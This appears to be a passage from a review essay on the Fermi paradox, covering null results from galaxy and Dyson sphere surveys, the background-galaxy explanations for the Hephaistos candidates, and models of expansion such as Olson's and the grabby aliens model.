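Suppose a fraction *f* of galaxies contains a civilization that a search would certainly notice. The chance of noticing none in *N* galaxies is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, or about e^(−*fN*) when *f* is small. This chance is 5 percent when *fN* is about 3, so a search that finds nothing sets a 95 percent upper limit on *f* of about 3/*N*. For the 100,000 galaxies in the 2015 G-HAT search, the limit is about one in 33,000.

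That figure applies to galaxies that reprocess more than 85 percent of their starlight into heat at roughly 100 to 600 K. It also applies at 50 percent if all 50 remaining galaxies are natural. If all 50 were artificial, the share would be one in 2,000. If all 563 objects above 25 percent were artificial, it would be about one in 180. Whatever the explanation for those objects, more than 99 percent of the surveyed galaxies turn less than a quarter of their starlight into heat that WISE can detect.

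The same rule makes the other searches easier to compare. The one-in-400 figure from Zackrisson and colleagues is one divided by the number of usable galaxies. Applying the rule changes it to about one in 130 at 95 percent confidence.

| Search | Galaxies that count | What a host galaxy would do | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annis, spirals only | about 20 | lose 75% of its visible light | about 15% |
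| Zackrisson and colleagues | about 400 | lose 75% of its visible light | 0.75% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | about 100,000 | turn over 85% of its starlight into warm heat | 0.003% |
| Lacki, 2016 | about 3 million | turn all its starlight into heat just above 2.7 K | 0.0001% |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | emit over 48 billion Suns of heat at 300 K | 0.015% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2026 | 129 | turn 25% of its starlight into heat above 100 K | 2.6% |

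Only about 20 of Annis's 57 spirals count here, because the rest would have been too faint for his sample after losing that much light. The second row assumes that all eleven faint galaxies are natural. Lacki's 2016 search has the lowest limit, but it covers only galaxies that are completely cloaked and extremely cold.

All these limits treat galaxies as independent trials. If civilizations can travel between galaxies, one civilization could fill a whole neighbourhood of them, and 100,000 galaxies would amount to fewer than 100,000 independent tests. The limits also describe how many galaxies are full, so what they imply for the expansion probability *q* depends on how many civilizations had the chance to fill them.

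### What could still be out there

Searches would probably have missed a civilization that captured 10 percent of its galaxy's starlight. In a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, that would be the output of three billion Suns. The 2015 search excluded everything below 25 percent. The 2026 method would probably detect 10 percent capture in an elliptical galaxy but miss it in most star-forming spirals, and it has been applied to only 129 galaxies so far.

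The civilization might even have enclosed most of the galaxy's stars. Wright and colleagues cite later work by Lacki on this possibility. A galaxy's few brightest stars supply most of its light, but small, dim stars are far more common and last much longer, which makes them attractive to a civilization that plans ahead. A civilization that enclosed only the small stars could hardly be called restrained, but it would collect too little energy to fit the expansion claim, because it would leave most of the starlight uncollected.

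Partial settlement is hard to see for similar reasons. Enclosing every star in a tenth of a galaxy would change its total light about as much as capturing a tenth of the light from every star. The settled region might not stand out in images either. In a simulation by Zackrisson and colleagues, settlement stops after half the stars are enclosed, and the galaxy's rotation then stretches the dark region into a spiral. After 250 million years, it looks much like ordinary dust lanes. How many galaxies should be partly settled depends on how quickly settlement spreads.

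Cold waste heat leaves a larger gap. WISE is useful down to about 100 K, and Lacki's 2016 search covers temperatures just above 2.7 K. At temperatures between those ranges, the main constraint is the missing-starlight test, which becomes much less effective once 90 percent of the light is gone. A galaxy that turned 99 percent of its starlight into heat at 30 K could escape detection in all of these searches. It would be almost black in visible light and very bright in the far infrared, which is unusual enough to be worth looking for. Its hydrogen gas would still emit radio waves, and radio surveys have found some candidate "dark galaxies" with gas but few visible stars, though most have little mass. The 2015 G-HAT team checked a set of these candidates and found no mid-infrared heat, but that doesn't rule out heat at 30 K.

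Half of the 92 galaxies that Garrett checked are within about 400 million light-years, so the light we see from them left at most about 400 million years ago, which is recent compared with the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. This delay does little to explain why we see no civilizations there, unless nearly all of them started late. But the observable universe contains at least 100 billion large galaxies, about a million times as many as G-HAT searched, and most are so far away that their light left billions of years ago.

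## Surveys of stars: Dyson sphere candidates and how they were explained

Galaxy surveys can detect captured starlight only where a civilization has spread to many stars. A civilization that enclosed only one Sun-like star would remove about one part in 30 billion of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, too little for any galaxy survey to detect. To look for civilizations that capture starlight but have not spread, astronomers have to measure stars one at a time, which in practice limits the search to the Milky Way.

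### Searches with IRAS

The first infrared catalogue large enough for this came from IRAS, a satellite launched in 1983 that recorded about 250,000 point-like sources. The astronomers Jugaku and Nishimura used it in 1991 to look for Dyson spheres around cool stars. The physicist Richard Carrigan published a larger search in 2009. He looked for complete spheres, which would hide their stars and give off only a smooth glow at a single temperature. He concluded from the sources' brightness at three wavelengths that fewer than one in 10,000 could be a sphere at 150 to 500 K. He also examined detailed spectra of about 11,000 sources and called 16 of them "somewhat interesting". Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) review these searches in *Project Hephaistos I* and find no convincing candidate in any of them.

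Carrigan's one in 10,000 is a share of infrared sources, so we can't tell from it what share of stars could have spheres. A search has to start from a list of stars to estimate that.

### Limits from 290 million stars

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, starts from the catalogue from Gaia, a European satellite that measured the distances and visible brightness of more than a billion stars. Astronomers use a star's distance to work out how much light it gives off, and so whether it is too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. This method can find only partial spheres, because Gaia has to detect some of the star's light.

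In the first paper, Suazo and colleagues considered partial spheres at temperatures between 100 and 1,000 K. They worked out where stars with such spheres would fall on four plots, each comparing visible brightness with brightness in one of the WISE bands. A star counted as compatible with a sphere only if it fell in the right region on all four plots. They then treated every compatible star as possibly having a sphere, including those that were probably just dusty.

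The table converts the paper's limits for 300 K spheres into numbers of stars. (A parsec is 3.26 light-years.)

| Distance from the Sun | Stars in sample | Spheres allowed at 10% capture or more | At 50% or more | At 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 parsecs | 265,724 | 1,800 | 50 | 5 |
| Up to 1,000 parsecs | 59 million | 7.6 million | 59,000 | 12,000 |
| Up to 5,000 parsecs | 290 million | 46 million | 2 million | 240,000 |

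Within 100 parsecs, fewer than about 2 stars in 100,000 could have a sphere that captures 90 percent of their light. Within 5,000 parsecs the limit is about 8 in 10,000. That sounds strict, but it would allow 240,000 nearly complete Dyson spheres. (The survey flagged fewer objects than that, because the paper calculates the share only among stars that Gaia could still see after they lost nine-tenths of their light.)

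The limits get weaker with distance for several reasons. Gaia detects many distant stars that are too faint for WISE, so a large infrared excess could go unnoticed. The big star-forming regions, with their dusty young stars, are all more than 100 parsecs away. Distances also become less certain, and a remote bright object, even one outside the Galaxy, can be mistaken for an ordinary star much closer to us.

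All five objects within 100 parsecs sit in clouds of gas and dust and are probably young stars, and newer Gaia data put at least four of them far beyond 100 parsecs. With all five ruled out, finding no spheres among 265,724 stars would give a 95 percent upper limit of about one star in 89,000, only modestly lower than the published one in 55,000. The survey is limited by the small number of stars close to the Sun and by lookalikes farther out, few of which have been studied. More than half of the 110 objects between 100 and 200 parsecs had no classification in the standard database.

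The survey might also entirely miss an agent that captured nearly all of its stars' light. By a rough calculation, Gaia could still detect a Sun-like star 100 parsecs away if a sphere hid 99.99 percent of its light. But most stars are red dwarfs, and Gaia could not detect a typical one at that distance if 98 or 99 percent of its light were hidden.

### Seven red dwarfs

The second Hephaistos paper, in 2024, went from setting limits to identifying individual candidates. The team started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs and looked for ones that were too bright at 12 and 22 microns but showed no obvious signs of youth. Seven remained, labelled A to G. All are M dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest ordinary stars.

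In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026), the Dyson spheres that would best fit the data have temperatures of 100 to 275 K and capture 7 to 17 percent of their stars' light. Even if all seven candidates had been real, they would not have matched what the expansion claim predicts, since each would leave more than four-fifths of its star's light unused. They would still have been a major discovery, because capturing a tenth of the light of even a dim red dwarf would supply roughly ten billion times as much power as humanity uses.

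Dust near the star, the obvious natural explanation, fit the candidates badly. Young stars have dusty discs, but they also tend to pull in gas, which makes hydrogen glow at a particular red wavelength. Korn and colleagues took spectra of A and D and of three similar stars, H, I and J, which had missed the 2024 list because their WISE detections were too weak. Four of the five showed no such glow, and star I showed only about as much as an ordinary active red dwarf. Young stars are also puffed up, so their surface gravity is weak, but the estimated gravity of all ten stars was normal for their type.

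Older stars can have dust too, if planets or other large bodies collide. But most of the known discs of this kind that are bright enough are around larger stars, and the few around M dwarfs come with the hydrogen glow. So explaining the candidates by collisions would have required a type of disc that nobody had seen.

### Galaxies behind the stars

The remaining natural explanation was that the infrared light came from a source other than the star. WISE images are blurred over about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a galaxy appears that close to a star in the sky, WISE merges their light.

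The leading explanation was hot dust-obscured galaxies, or "hot DOGs", in which warm dust hides a giant black hole that is swallowing matter. These galaxies are faint in visible light and bright at 12 and 22 microns, so an ordinary star with one behind it looks a lot like a star with a cool partial Dyson sphere. This explanation also fits the fact that all the candidates are M dwarfs, because a faint galaxy can outshine a dim star in the infrared much more easily than it can outshine a bright one.

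The first evidence that background galaxies were responsible came from radio catalogues, in which Ren, Garrett and Siemion found sources near candidates A, B and G in 2024. The candidates are M dwarfs, which rarely give off steady radio waves that surveys can detect, while galaxies with active black holes often do. Sharper radio images in 2025 showed that the source near G is an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The 12- and 22-micron light that WISE recorded is centred on this galaxy, so it comes from the galaxy rather than the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) describes these results and a 2024 estimate by the astronomer Andrew Blain that hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs) are common enough to explain all seven candidates as chance alignments.

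In 2024, the Hephaistos team concluded that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) re-examine that estimate in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper to find out what went wrong. The original figures implied that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The team applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns, which gives about two alignments. But some of those stars were in that group only because a galaxy had added its light to theirs, so the rate should have been applied to all 5 million stars, which gives about 60.

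Sixty is an overestimate, because most of those galaxies would also have shown up in visible light and failed the other checks. Explaining seven candidates would require about 0.5 of the very red ones per square degree of sky, but surveys of distant hot DOGs have found only 0.032, about 17 times fewer. Those surveys counted brighter galaxies, however, and Zackrisson and colleagues think the number could plausibly be ten times higher for galaxies as faint as the candidates.

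That would close most of the gap, and two other facts narrow it further. The galaxy near G is more than 5 arcseconds away, so a radius of 3.25 arcseconds is too small, and using 5 arcseconds lowers the required number to about 0.23 per square degree. Other kinds of dusty galaxy can also cause the confusion, and one of the candidates later turned out to be such a case. Chance alignment is therefore a reasonable explanation for the whole group, though nobody has yet counted galaxies this faint to confirm it.

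### Position shifts and the Webb images

If a galaxy is responsible, the centre of the WISE image should move away from the star at longer wavelengths. Ren and colleagues tested this for every candidate except G, and also for H, I and J. They compared the centre of each WISE image with the star's Gaia position, corrected for the star's movement across the sky, and did the same for 155 ordinary M dwarfs.

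B and C gave the strongest results. The 12-micron light near B is centred 2.8 arcseconds from the star but 0.5 arcseconds from the radio source. The light near C is centred 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that a near-infrared survey lists as a probable galaxy. These results are persuasive because both positions closely match those of objects that could produce the light. The shifts alone would be weak evidence, since the scatter among the ordinary stars suggests that shifts this large would occur about 40 percent of the time.

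The case of A is less clear. A radio source lies about 1.3 arcseconds from it, close enough for the two to blend. The WISE images of A are also well off-centre at the two shortest wavelengths, where an ordinary star's light should dominate. Ren and colleagues call contamination "highly probable" but have no image that separates a galaxy from the star. They rate the evidence for E, F, H and J as ambiguous and the evidence for D and I as weak.

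Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in 2025 then showed that a weak rating means little. Its images of D and E were far sharper than those from WISE, and Zackrisson and colleagues found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A sphere that fitted the WISE data would be less than 1 AU from its star and, at the stars' distances from Earth, would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so it could not appear as a separate object an arcsecond away.

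The galaxy near D appears to be a hot dust-obscured galaxy, and its light has travelled for more than 7 billion years. The galaxy near E is dusty and full of young stars, and its light has travelled for more than 4 billion years. At 15 microns, the star accounts for only about 2 percent of the combined light in D and 10 percent in E.

The star in D is about as bright at 5.6 and 10 microns as an ordinary M dwarf should be. The result for E is a little less clear, because a bright clump of the galaxy overlaps the star, and the team could measure the star separately only at 5.6 microns. WISE also recorded about three times as much 22-micron light from E as the Webb spectrum shows. The team doesn't know why, though part of the reason may be that the Webb measurement missed light from the galaxy's outskirts. These uncertainties don't strengthen the case for a Dyson sphere, because the light at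 the star's position has the same spectral features as the rest of the galaxy.

| Candidate | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Settled | Webb images and spectra show galaxies about 1 arcsecond away |
| G | Settled | Radio images show an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B | Probably explained | Infrared light is centred on a radio source |
| C | Probably explained | Infrared light is centred on a probable galaxy |
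| A | Probably explained, on weaker evidence | Radio source almost in line with the star |
| F | Not individually explained | Slight position shift at one wavelength |
| H, J | Not individually explained | Faint objects nearby, but none at the centre of the 12-micron light |
| I | Not individually explained | No suspect found |

Of the original seven, three are settled, three are probably explained and only F lacks an explanation of its own. That doesn't make F a promising candidate. Before Webb observed D, there was less evidence of a galaxy behind it than there is now for F. Webb's observations supported the galaxy explanation for both D and E, although it had looked fairly weak for them because neither had a radio source. The lack of radio waves from F is only weak evidence against a galaxy there, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known hot DOGs. Korn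 and colleagues now call background galaxies the leading hypothesis for all ten stars, and more observations are under way. The Webb programme includes A, but the paper on D and E gives no results for it.

The same confusion will affect future searches that rely on WISE. In *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Dorminey 2026), Korn says that sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s may eventually solve the problem. The telescopes that Zackrisson and colleagues list would only partly solve it. PRIMA could cover a quarter of the sky, but its images would be blurred over about 5 arcseconds, too much to separate the stars of candidates D and E from the galaxies near them. GREX-PLUS would come close to separating them, but only at 5 to 8 microns, where a sphere at 180 K gives off little of its heat.

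### How much the star surveys say about capture without spread

The 2024 search probably excluded a significant share of any real spheres. For example, it treated variable brightness as a sign of youth, but Suazo and colleagues point out that a swarm with large panels could make its star flicker as the panels pass in front. So even if every candidate is a galaxy, the search probably doesn't show that fewer than one in 1.7 million stars has a sphere, which is the limit given by applying the usual rule for zero detections to all 5 million stars. The 2022 limits are weaker but safer, because they count every lookalike as a possible sphere.

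Those limits still allow for many civilizations that have enclosed only their own star. Suppose the Milky Way has 200 billion stars and 10,000 such civilizations, the number Hart used. That is one sphere per 20 million stars. The 100-parsec sample would have about a 1 percent chance of containing one, and the 5 million stars of the 2024 search about a 22 percent chance. The 5,000-parsec sample would contain around 15, but they would be hard to distinguish from a far larger number of dusty objects that look similar. If nearby stars are typical, even the 100-parsec limit would allow more than 3 million nearly complete spheres across the Galaxy. So not finding one is weak evidence against the idea that civilizations usually capture their own star's light, unless civilizations are extremely common.

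The surveys are much more informative about a civilization that spreads widely but encloses few stars. If one had settled the whole Milky Way but enclosed only one star in a thousand, the Galaxy's total light would hardly change, and a survey like G-HAT run from another galaxy would find nothing unusual. But about 270 of the spheres would lie within 100 parsecs of the Sun. If they captured 90 percent of their stars' light and ran at about 300 K, the 2022 search should have flagged nearly all of them. It flagged five objects, all probably young stars.

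## Models of how fast expansion spreads and what we should see

The null results count against the expansion claim only if expanders would have had time to become visible. Within the Milky Way, lack of time is a weak explanation, because in nearly every model expanders fill the galaxy in far less than its age. Between galaxies, however, a fast expander arrives soon after its own light, so even a half-full universe could look empty from most of the places where new civilizations appear.

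### Filling one galaxy

Hart got his figure of 650,000 years by assuming that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and hardly ever stop. In 1978, Jones simulated a slower process in which only crowded systems send out ships. The frontier moved at 6 percent of the ships' speed, so with ships as fast as Hart's, it would take about 17 million years to cross the Galaxy.

In 1981, William Newman and Carl Sagan estimated a much longer time. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), they reasoned that a civilization must keep its population growth low to last, and would then have little need for new planets. With no growth, settling the Galaxy could take about 10 billion years. Newman and Sagan also expected each civilization to stop colonizing eventually. They argued that if it stopped within three million years, we should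 not expect it to have reached Earth.

Wright and colleagues reject crowding as a motive for expansion, because colony ships could never carry away enough people to relieve it. They also note that the 1981 model keeps the stars fixed, whereas real stars drift past each other at around 30 kilometres per second, so a settled system keeps getting new neighbours. For their own, deliberately pessimistic estimate, they assume that ships go no faster than today's interplanetary probes, have a range of 33 light-years and never improve, and that each settled system launches one every 10,000 years. The Galaxy still fills within 100 million to a billion years, even if no settlement's population grows.

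Percolation models, such as one Geoffrey Landis published in 1998, suggest another way expansion could miss Earth. In these models, ships have a maximum range, and some colonies permanently stop sending them. Those colonies can surround empty regions thousands of light-years across and keep ships from reaching them. But these models usually keep the stars fixed too. A star moving at 30 kilometres per second drifts 3,000 light-years in about 30 million years, so an empty region shouldn't last long unless nearly all the colonies that drift into it have stopped launching ships.

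Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated settlement among moving stars and assumed that only some systems are worth settling. They call this restriction the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a planet that looks habitable but isn't. If the stars stood still, ships with a range of 10 light-years could spread freely only if at least about 38 percent of systems were suitable. If 10 percent were suitable, the ships would need a range of about 16 light-years. With shorter ranges or fewer suitable systems, the settlement frontier advances only as stars drift into range, but the fastest stars still carry it across the Galaxy in at most 300 million years.

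| Model | What sets the pace | Time for the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | Ships at 0.1 of light speed, few stops | 650,000 years to cross |
| Jones, 1978 | Only crowded systems send ships | 17 million years to cross, at Hart's ship speed |
| Newman and Sagan | No population growth, fixed stars | Up to 10 billion years to settle |
| Wright and colleagues | Ships at 0.0001 of light speed, moving stars | 100 million to 1 billion years to settle |
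| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues | Drift of the fastest stars | At most 300 million years to cross |

Filling territory with settlements takes longer than crossing it. But growing from one settled system to 100 billion takes only about 36 doublings, so a single civilization could do it in 10 billion years if the number of its settlements doubled about every 270 million years.

These times also determine how often a survey should catch a galaxy partly settled. Wright and colleagues divide a settling time of 100 million years by a galaxy's age of 10 billion years, which gives about 1 percent of the galaxies that ever fill. At the slow end of their range, it would be 10 percent. Either way, partly settled galaxies can't account for many missing detections.

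Limited settlement lifetimes better reconcile expansion with the lack of visible evidence. When Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues include them in their model, the Galaxy can reach a balance between new settlements and dying ones, with long-lived clusters of inhabited systems surrounded by large empty regions. Earth might never have had visitors, or it might have had some so long ago that no trace remains. Hart's conclusion that humanity is alone would then not follow from Fact A. The empty regions would also weaken the galaxy's waste heat signal, possibly below G-HAT's cutoff. However, a population that indefinitely leaves most of its galaxy's starlight unused doesn't fit the expansion claim.

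### Launching from Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that any civilization able to settle other stars could also settle other galaxies, because the main difference is a longer wait. They use von Neumann probes and assume that the self-copying part, the replicator, has a mass of 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Magnetic guns or lasers would launch each probe, so it would need fuel only to slow down.

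The power would come from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material into space, and half of that material becomes new collectors within five years. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. By a rough calculation, each five-year cycle multiplies the collecting area by several hundred, so about six cycles are enough to build the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving Mercury in the last four years.

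That 31-year schedule looks far too optimistic because of the heat it would produce. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan supplies ten times as much. If the other nine-tenths turned into heat on the planet over four years, the surface would have to be at about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Keeping the rock solid at 1,000 K would stretch the job to more than 100,000 years unless most of the processing happened elsewhere. The argument still holds, since 100,000 years is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

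Once the swarm exists, launching takes little time. The figures below are for the 30-gram replicator, assuming the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and the launchers waste half of that.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (light = 1) | Mass of probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
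| Fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,000 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. Slowing 30 grams from half the speed of light with a fission rocket takes a 31-tonne probe, but slowing it from 80 percent would take one of 32 million tonnes. They also warn that ten times more dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of galaxies. By their own formula, however, even with that much dust, 40 of the fastest probes per target would be enough for galaxies out to about 1.4 billion light-years, though the most distant galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions.

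The same calculation, run backwards, shows how many galaxies could have sent probes here by now. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 percent of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about the engineering, Hart's Fact A is therefore evidence about millions of galaxies.

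Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weakens one reason for expecting expanders to be conspicuous. Hanson's argument from competition requires many generations of colonies for the greediest to become dominant. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets and can reach every star in two or three generations, which, as they point out, leaves little room for selection. They also suggest that a civilization might occupy the universe only to stop others from doing so, leaving behind probes that use very little energy. Such a civilization would have spread everywhere without capturing much starlight.

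### Expanders that arrive just after their light

If probes can cross between galaxies, each expander becomes a growing sphere that contains many of them. The physicist S. Jay Olson introduced a model of such spheres in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). The mathematics is the same as for bubbles that form and grow during a phase transition, as in boiling water. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives two simple formulas:

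Unoccupied share of space = e^(−αv³s)

Expected number of visible expanders = α(1 − v³)s

Here v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and α is the peak rate at which expanders appear, per cubic billion light-years per billion years. α equals the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage multiplied by the expansion probability *q*. This α is unrelated to the one for absorbed starlight in the waste heat budget. The quantity s is the volume of space and time from which light could have reached Earth by now, with more weight on eras that suit life. Olson's value for s is about 1,268, in units that match α's.

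On average, αs expanders appear early enough and near enough for their light to have reached Earth. An expander must have started closer for its probes to have arrived too. Since any given moment in the past, probes could have travelled v times as far as light, so the volume from which they could have reached Earth is v³ times as large. The average number of expanders whose probes have arrived is therefore αv³s, and if expanders appear at random, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−αv³s). The average number whose light has arrived but whose probes have not is αs − αv³s.

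If αs is 1, the expected number of visible expanders is 0.875 at half the speed of light, 0.27 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99. It is also useful to compare the three speeds when expanders already hold half of space:

| Speed, v | v³ | 1 − v³ | Expected visible expanders | Chance that at least one is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 4.9 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.02 | 2% |

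The faster an expander moves, the less time passes between its first light reaching us and its arrival. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, an expander that starts a billion light-years away and moves at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after its first light. At 0.9 times the speed of light the gap is about 110 million years, and at 0.99 it is about 10 million.

If expanders take over every planet, or at least prevent new civilizations from developing independently, then observers like us can arise only in space they haven't reached. This observer selection effect makes Fact A much weaker evidence, because every civilization at humanity's stage would find its own galaxy unoccupied, however full the rest of the universe was. The effect doesn't guarantee that distant galaxies will look empty. If the universe were half full of expanders spreading at half the speed of light,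 a complete search would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding nothing, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against that scenario. If they spread at 0.99 times the speed of light, the chance would be 98 percent, and the same result would be almost no evidence.

Existing surveys mostly cover much shorter distances than that. If we again assume that expanders hold half of space, a rough calculation from Olson's geometry puts the chance of seeing any occupied galaxy within 400 million light-years at about one in six if they expand at half the speed of light, 2 percent at 0.9 times the speed of light and 0.2 percent at 0.99 times. The nearby null results therefore do little to rule out fast intergalactic expanders, but they are much better evidence against civilizations that fill one galaxy and stop.

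Olson doubts that many civilizations would stop at the edge of their galaxy, since one that can cross a galaxy already has most of what it needs to leave it. He estimates that at most about eight isolated Type III galaxies would be visible in the universe, assuming that civilizations that stop appear no more often than expanders and that expanders move at half the speed of light. G-HAT searched about a millionth of the large galaxies in the observable universe, so it would almost certainly have missed all eight. But if travel between galaxies is much harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think, stopping at the edge would be normal, and G-HAT's limits would be much stronger evidence about whether civilizations expand.

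Olson (2015) calculates in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* that the nearest visible expanding civilization would typically cover around 1 percent of the sky, about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. To find one, astronomers would have to compare large groups of galaxies at distances of around a billion light-years. They might still find nothing, because the average number of visible civilizations is below one in every scenario with expansion at 0.9 of light speed in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015).

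Expansion speed matters a great deal, and Olson argues that it would be roughly the same for all expanders. Launching a probe gets much harder over a narrow range of speeds, so every advanced civilization would run into about the same practical limit. He is far less sure about α, and estimates of it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Olson's model doesn't require most civilizations to want to expand. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), he cites the convergence thesis and suggests that even if advanced species usually lived like monks, one that carelessly built a superintelligent AI could still start an expanding sphere. A few such accidents would be enough for his formulas to apply, but far from enough to support the claim that almost all advanced agents expand.

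### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) develops a closely related model of "grabby" aliens. Grabby civilizations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and prevent civilizations like ours from appearing there. They keep that space until another grabby civilization displaces them. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how often grabby civilizations begin, and how fast they expand.

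The first parameter comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Life might have to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On the rare planets where life completes them all, the steps are evenly spaced on average, no matter how hard each one is. The gaps between major steps in Earth's history therefore hint at how many hard steps there were.

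Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and Earth will stay suitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion, out of roughly 5.4 billion in total. There were 12 or 13 hard steps if 0.4 billion years is a typical gap, or about four if 1.1 billion is. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible, a range based on very few data points.

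"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilizations begin by treating humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin. The paper argues that this works even if humanity never becomes grabby, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

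The estimate of expansion speed is based on the absence of visible alien civilizations. In the model, grabby civilizations control a third to a half of the universe, on average, when new ones begin. Slow ones would take up large, obvious parts of the sky, so speeds below about a third of light speed fit badly with what we see. Even at half the speed of light with a power of 6, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilizations would already see another's territory. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the real speed is above half the speed of light.

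With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also limits how many quieter civilizations there can be. Hanson and colleagues define R as the number of non-grabby civilizations for each grabby one, so *q* is about 1/R. R must be above 10,000 for even one other civilization, on average, to have ever existed in the Milky Way. It must be above 10 million for one to be active here now, assuming civilizations last a million years. So if *q* is near one half, humanity is almost certainly the first civilization in the Galaxy, and we should expect the null results from nearby stars.

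The model assumes that some advanced agents expand and works out how fast they must do so for us not to have seen them, so it does not test whether advanced agents expand. If astronomers had found huge alien territories, the same method would have given a lower speed. An empty sky is therefore consistent with the expansion claim but is not evidence for it. The model's only independent support is its explanation of why humanity appeared so early.

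### Is humanity early?

About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets can host life, the Tⁿ rule puts most civilizations in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early, because they would take most of the remaining planets before later civilizations could arise there.

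One objection is that small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life. Their planets tend to keep one side permanently facing the star and to be hit by flares, and they may lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that the objection works only if small stars are ruled out almost completely, which assumes that life can develop only along a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems.

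This is a reasonable reply, but nobody knows whether such planets have ever produced even simple life. Olson's 2015 model shows how much this matters. When he counts only Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, humanity appears only slightly before the average date, even without expanders.

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea of hard steps, but in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. A development that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first success may have blocked later attempts. On this view, humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them.

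The grabby aliens model can accommodate part of this criticism, because it allows for delays that take time without adding to *n*. A lower *n* also doesn't resolve the puzzle of why humanity is so early. If planets around the smallest stars are as suitable as any others and stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1 percent for every value of *n* that Hanson and colleagues tried. The case for earliness therefore depends at least as much on small stars as on hard steps.

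It also depends on treating humanity as a random draw from all civilizations, including those that would appear trillions of years from now. Someone who rejects that rule may see nothing to explain. Other rules lead to different estimates. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, use one of them, the Self-Indication Assumption, to work out what a search would imply about *q* and *v*.

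Even if the deadline is real, expanders could impose it by occupying planets or stopping new civilizations from developing, without enclosing stars. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that occupied space looks only slightly different and that astronomers haven't noticed yet. In that case, we couldn't infer expanders' speed from the empty sky, and they could be slow. The sky might then contain many faint circular borders between occupied and unoccupied regions, which astronomers could look for.

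## Probability models: is life rare, or is expansion rare?

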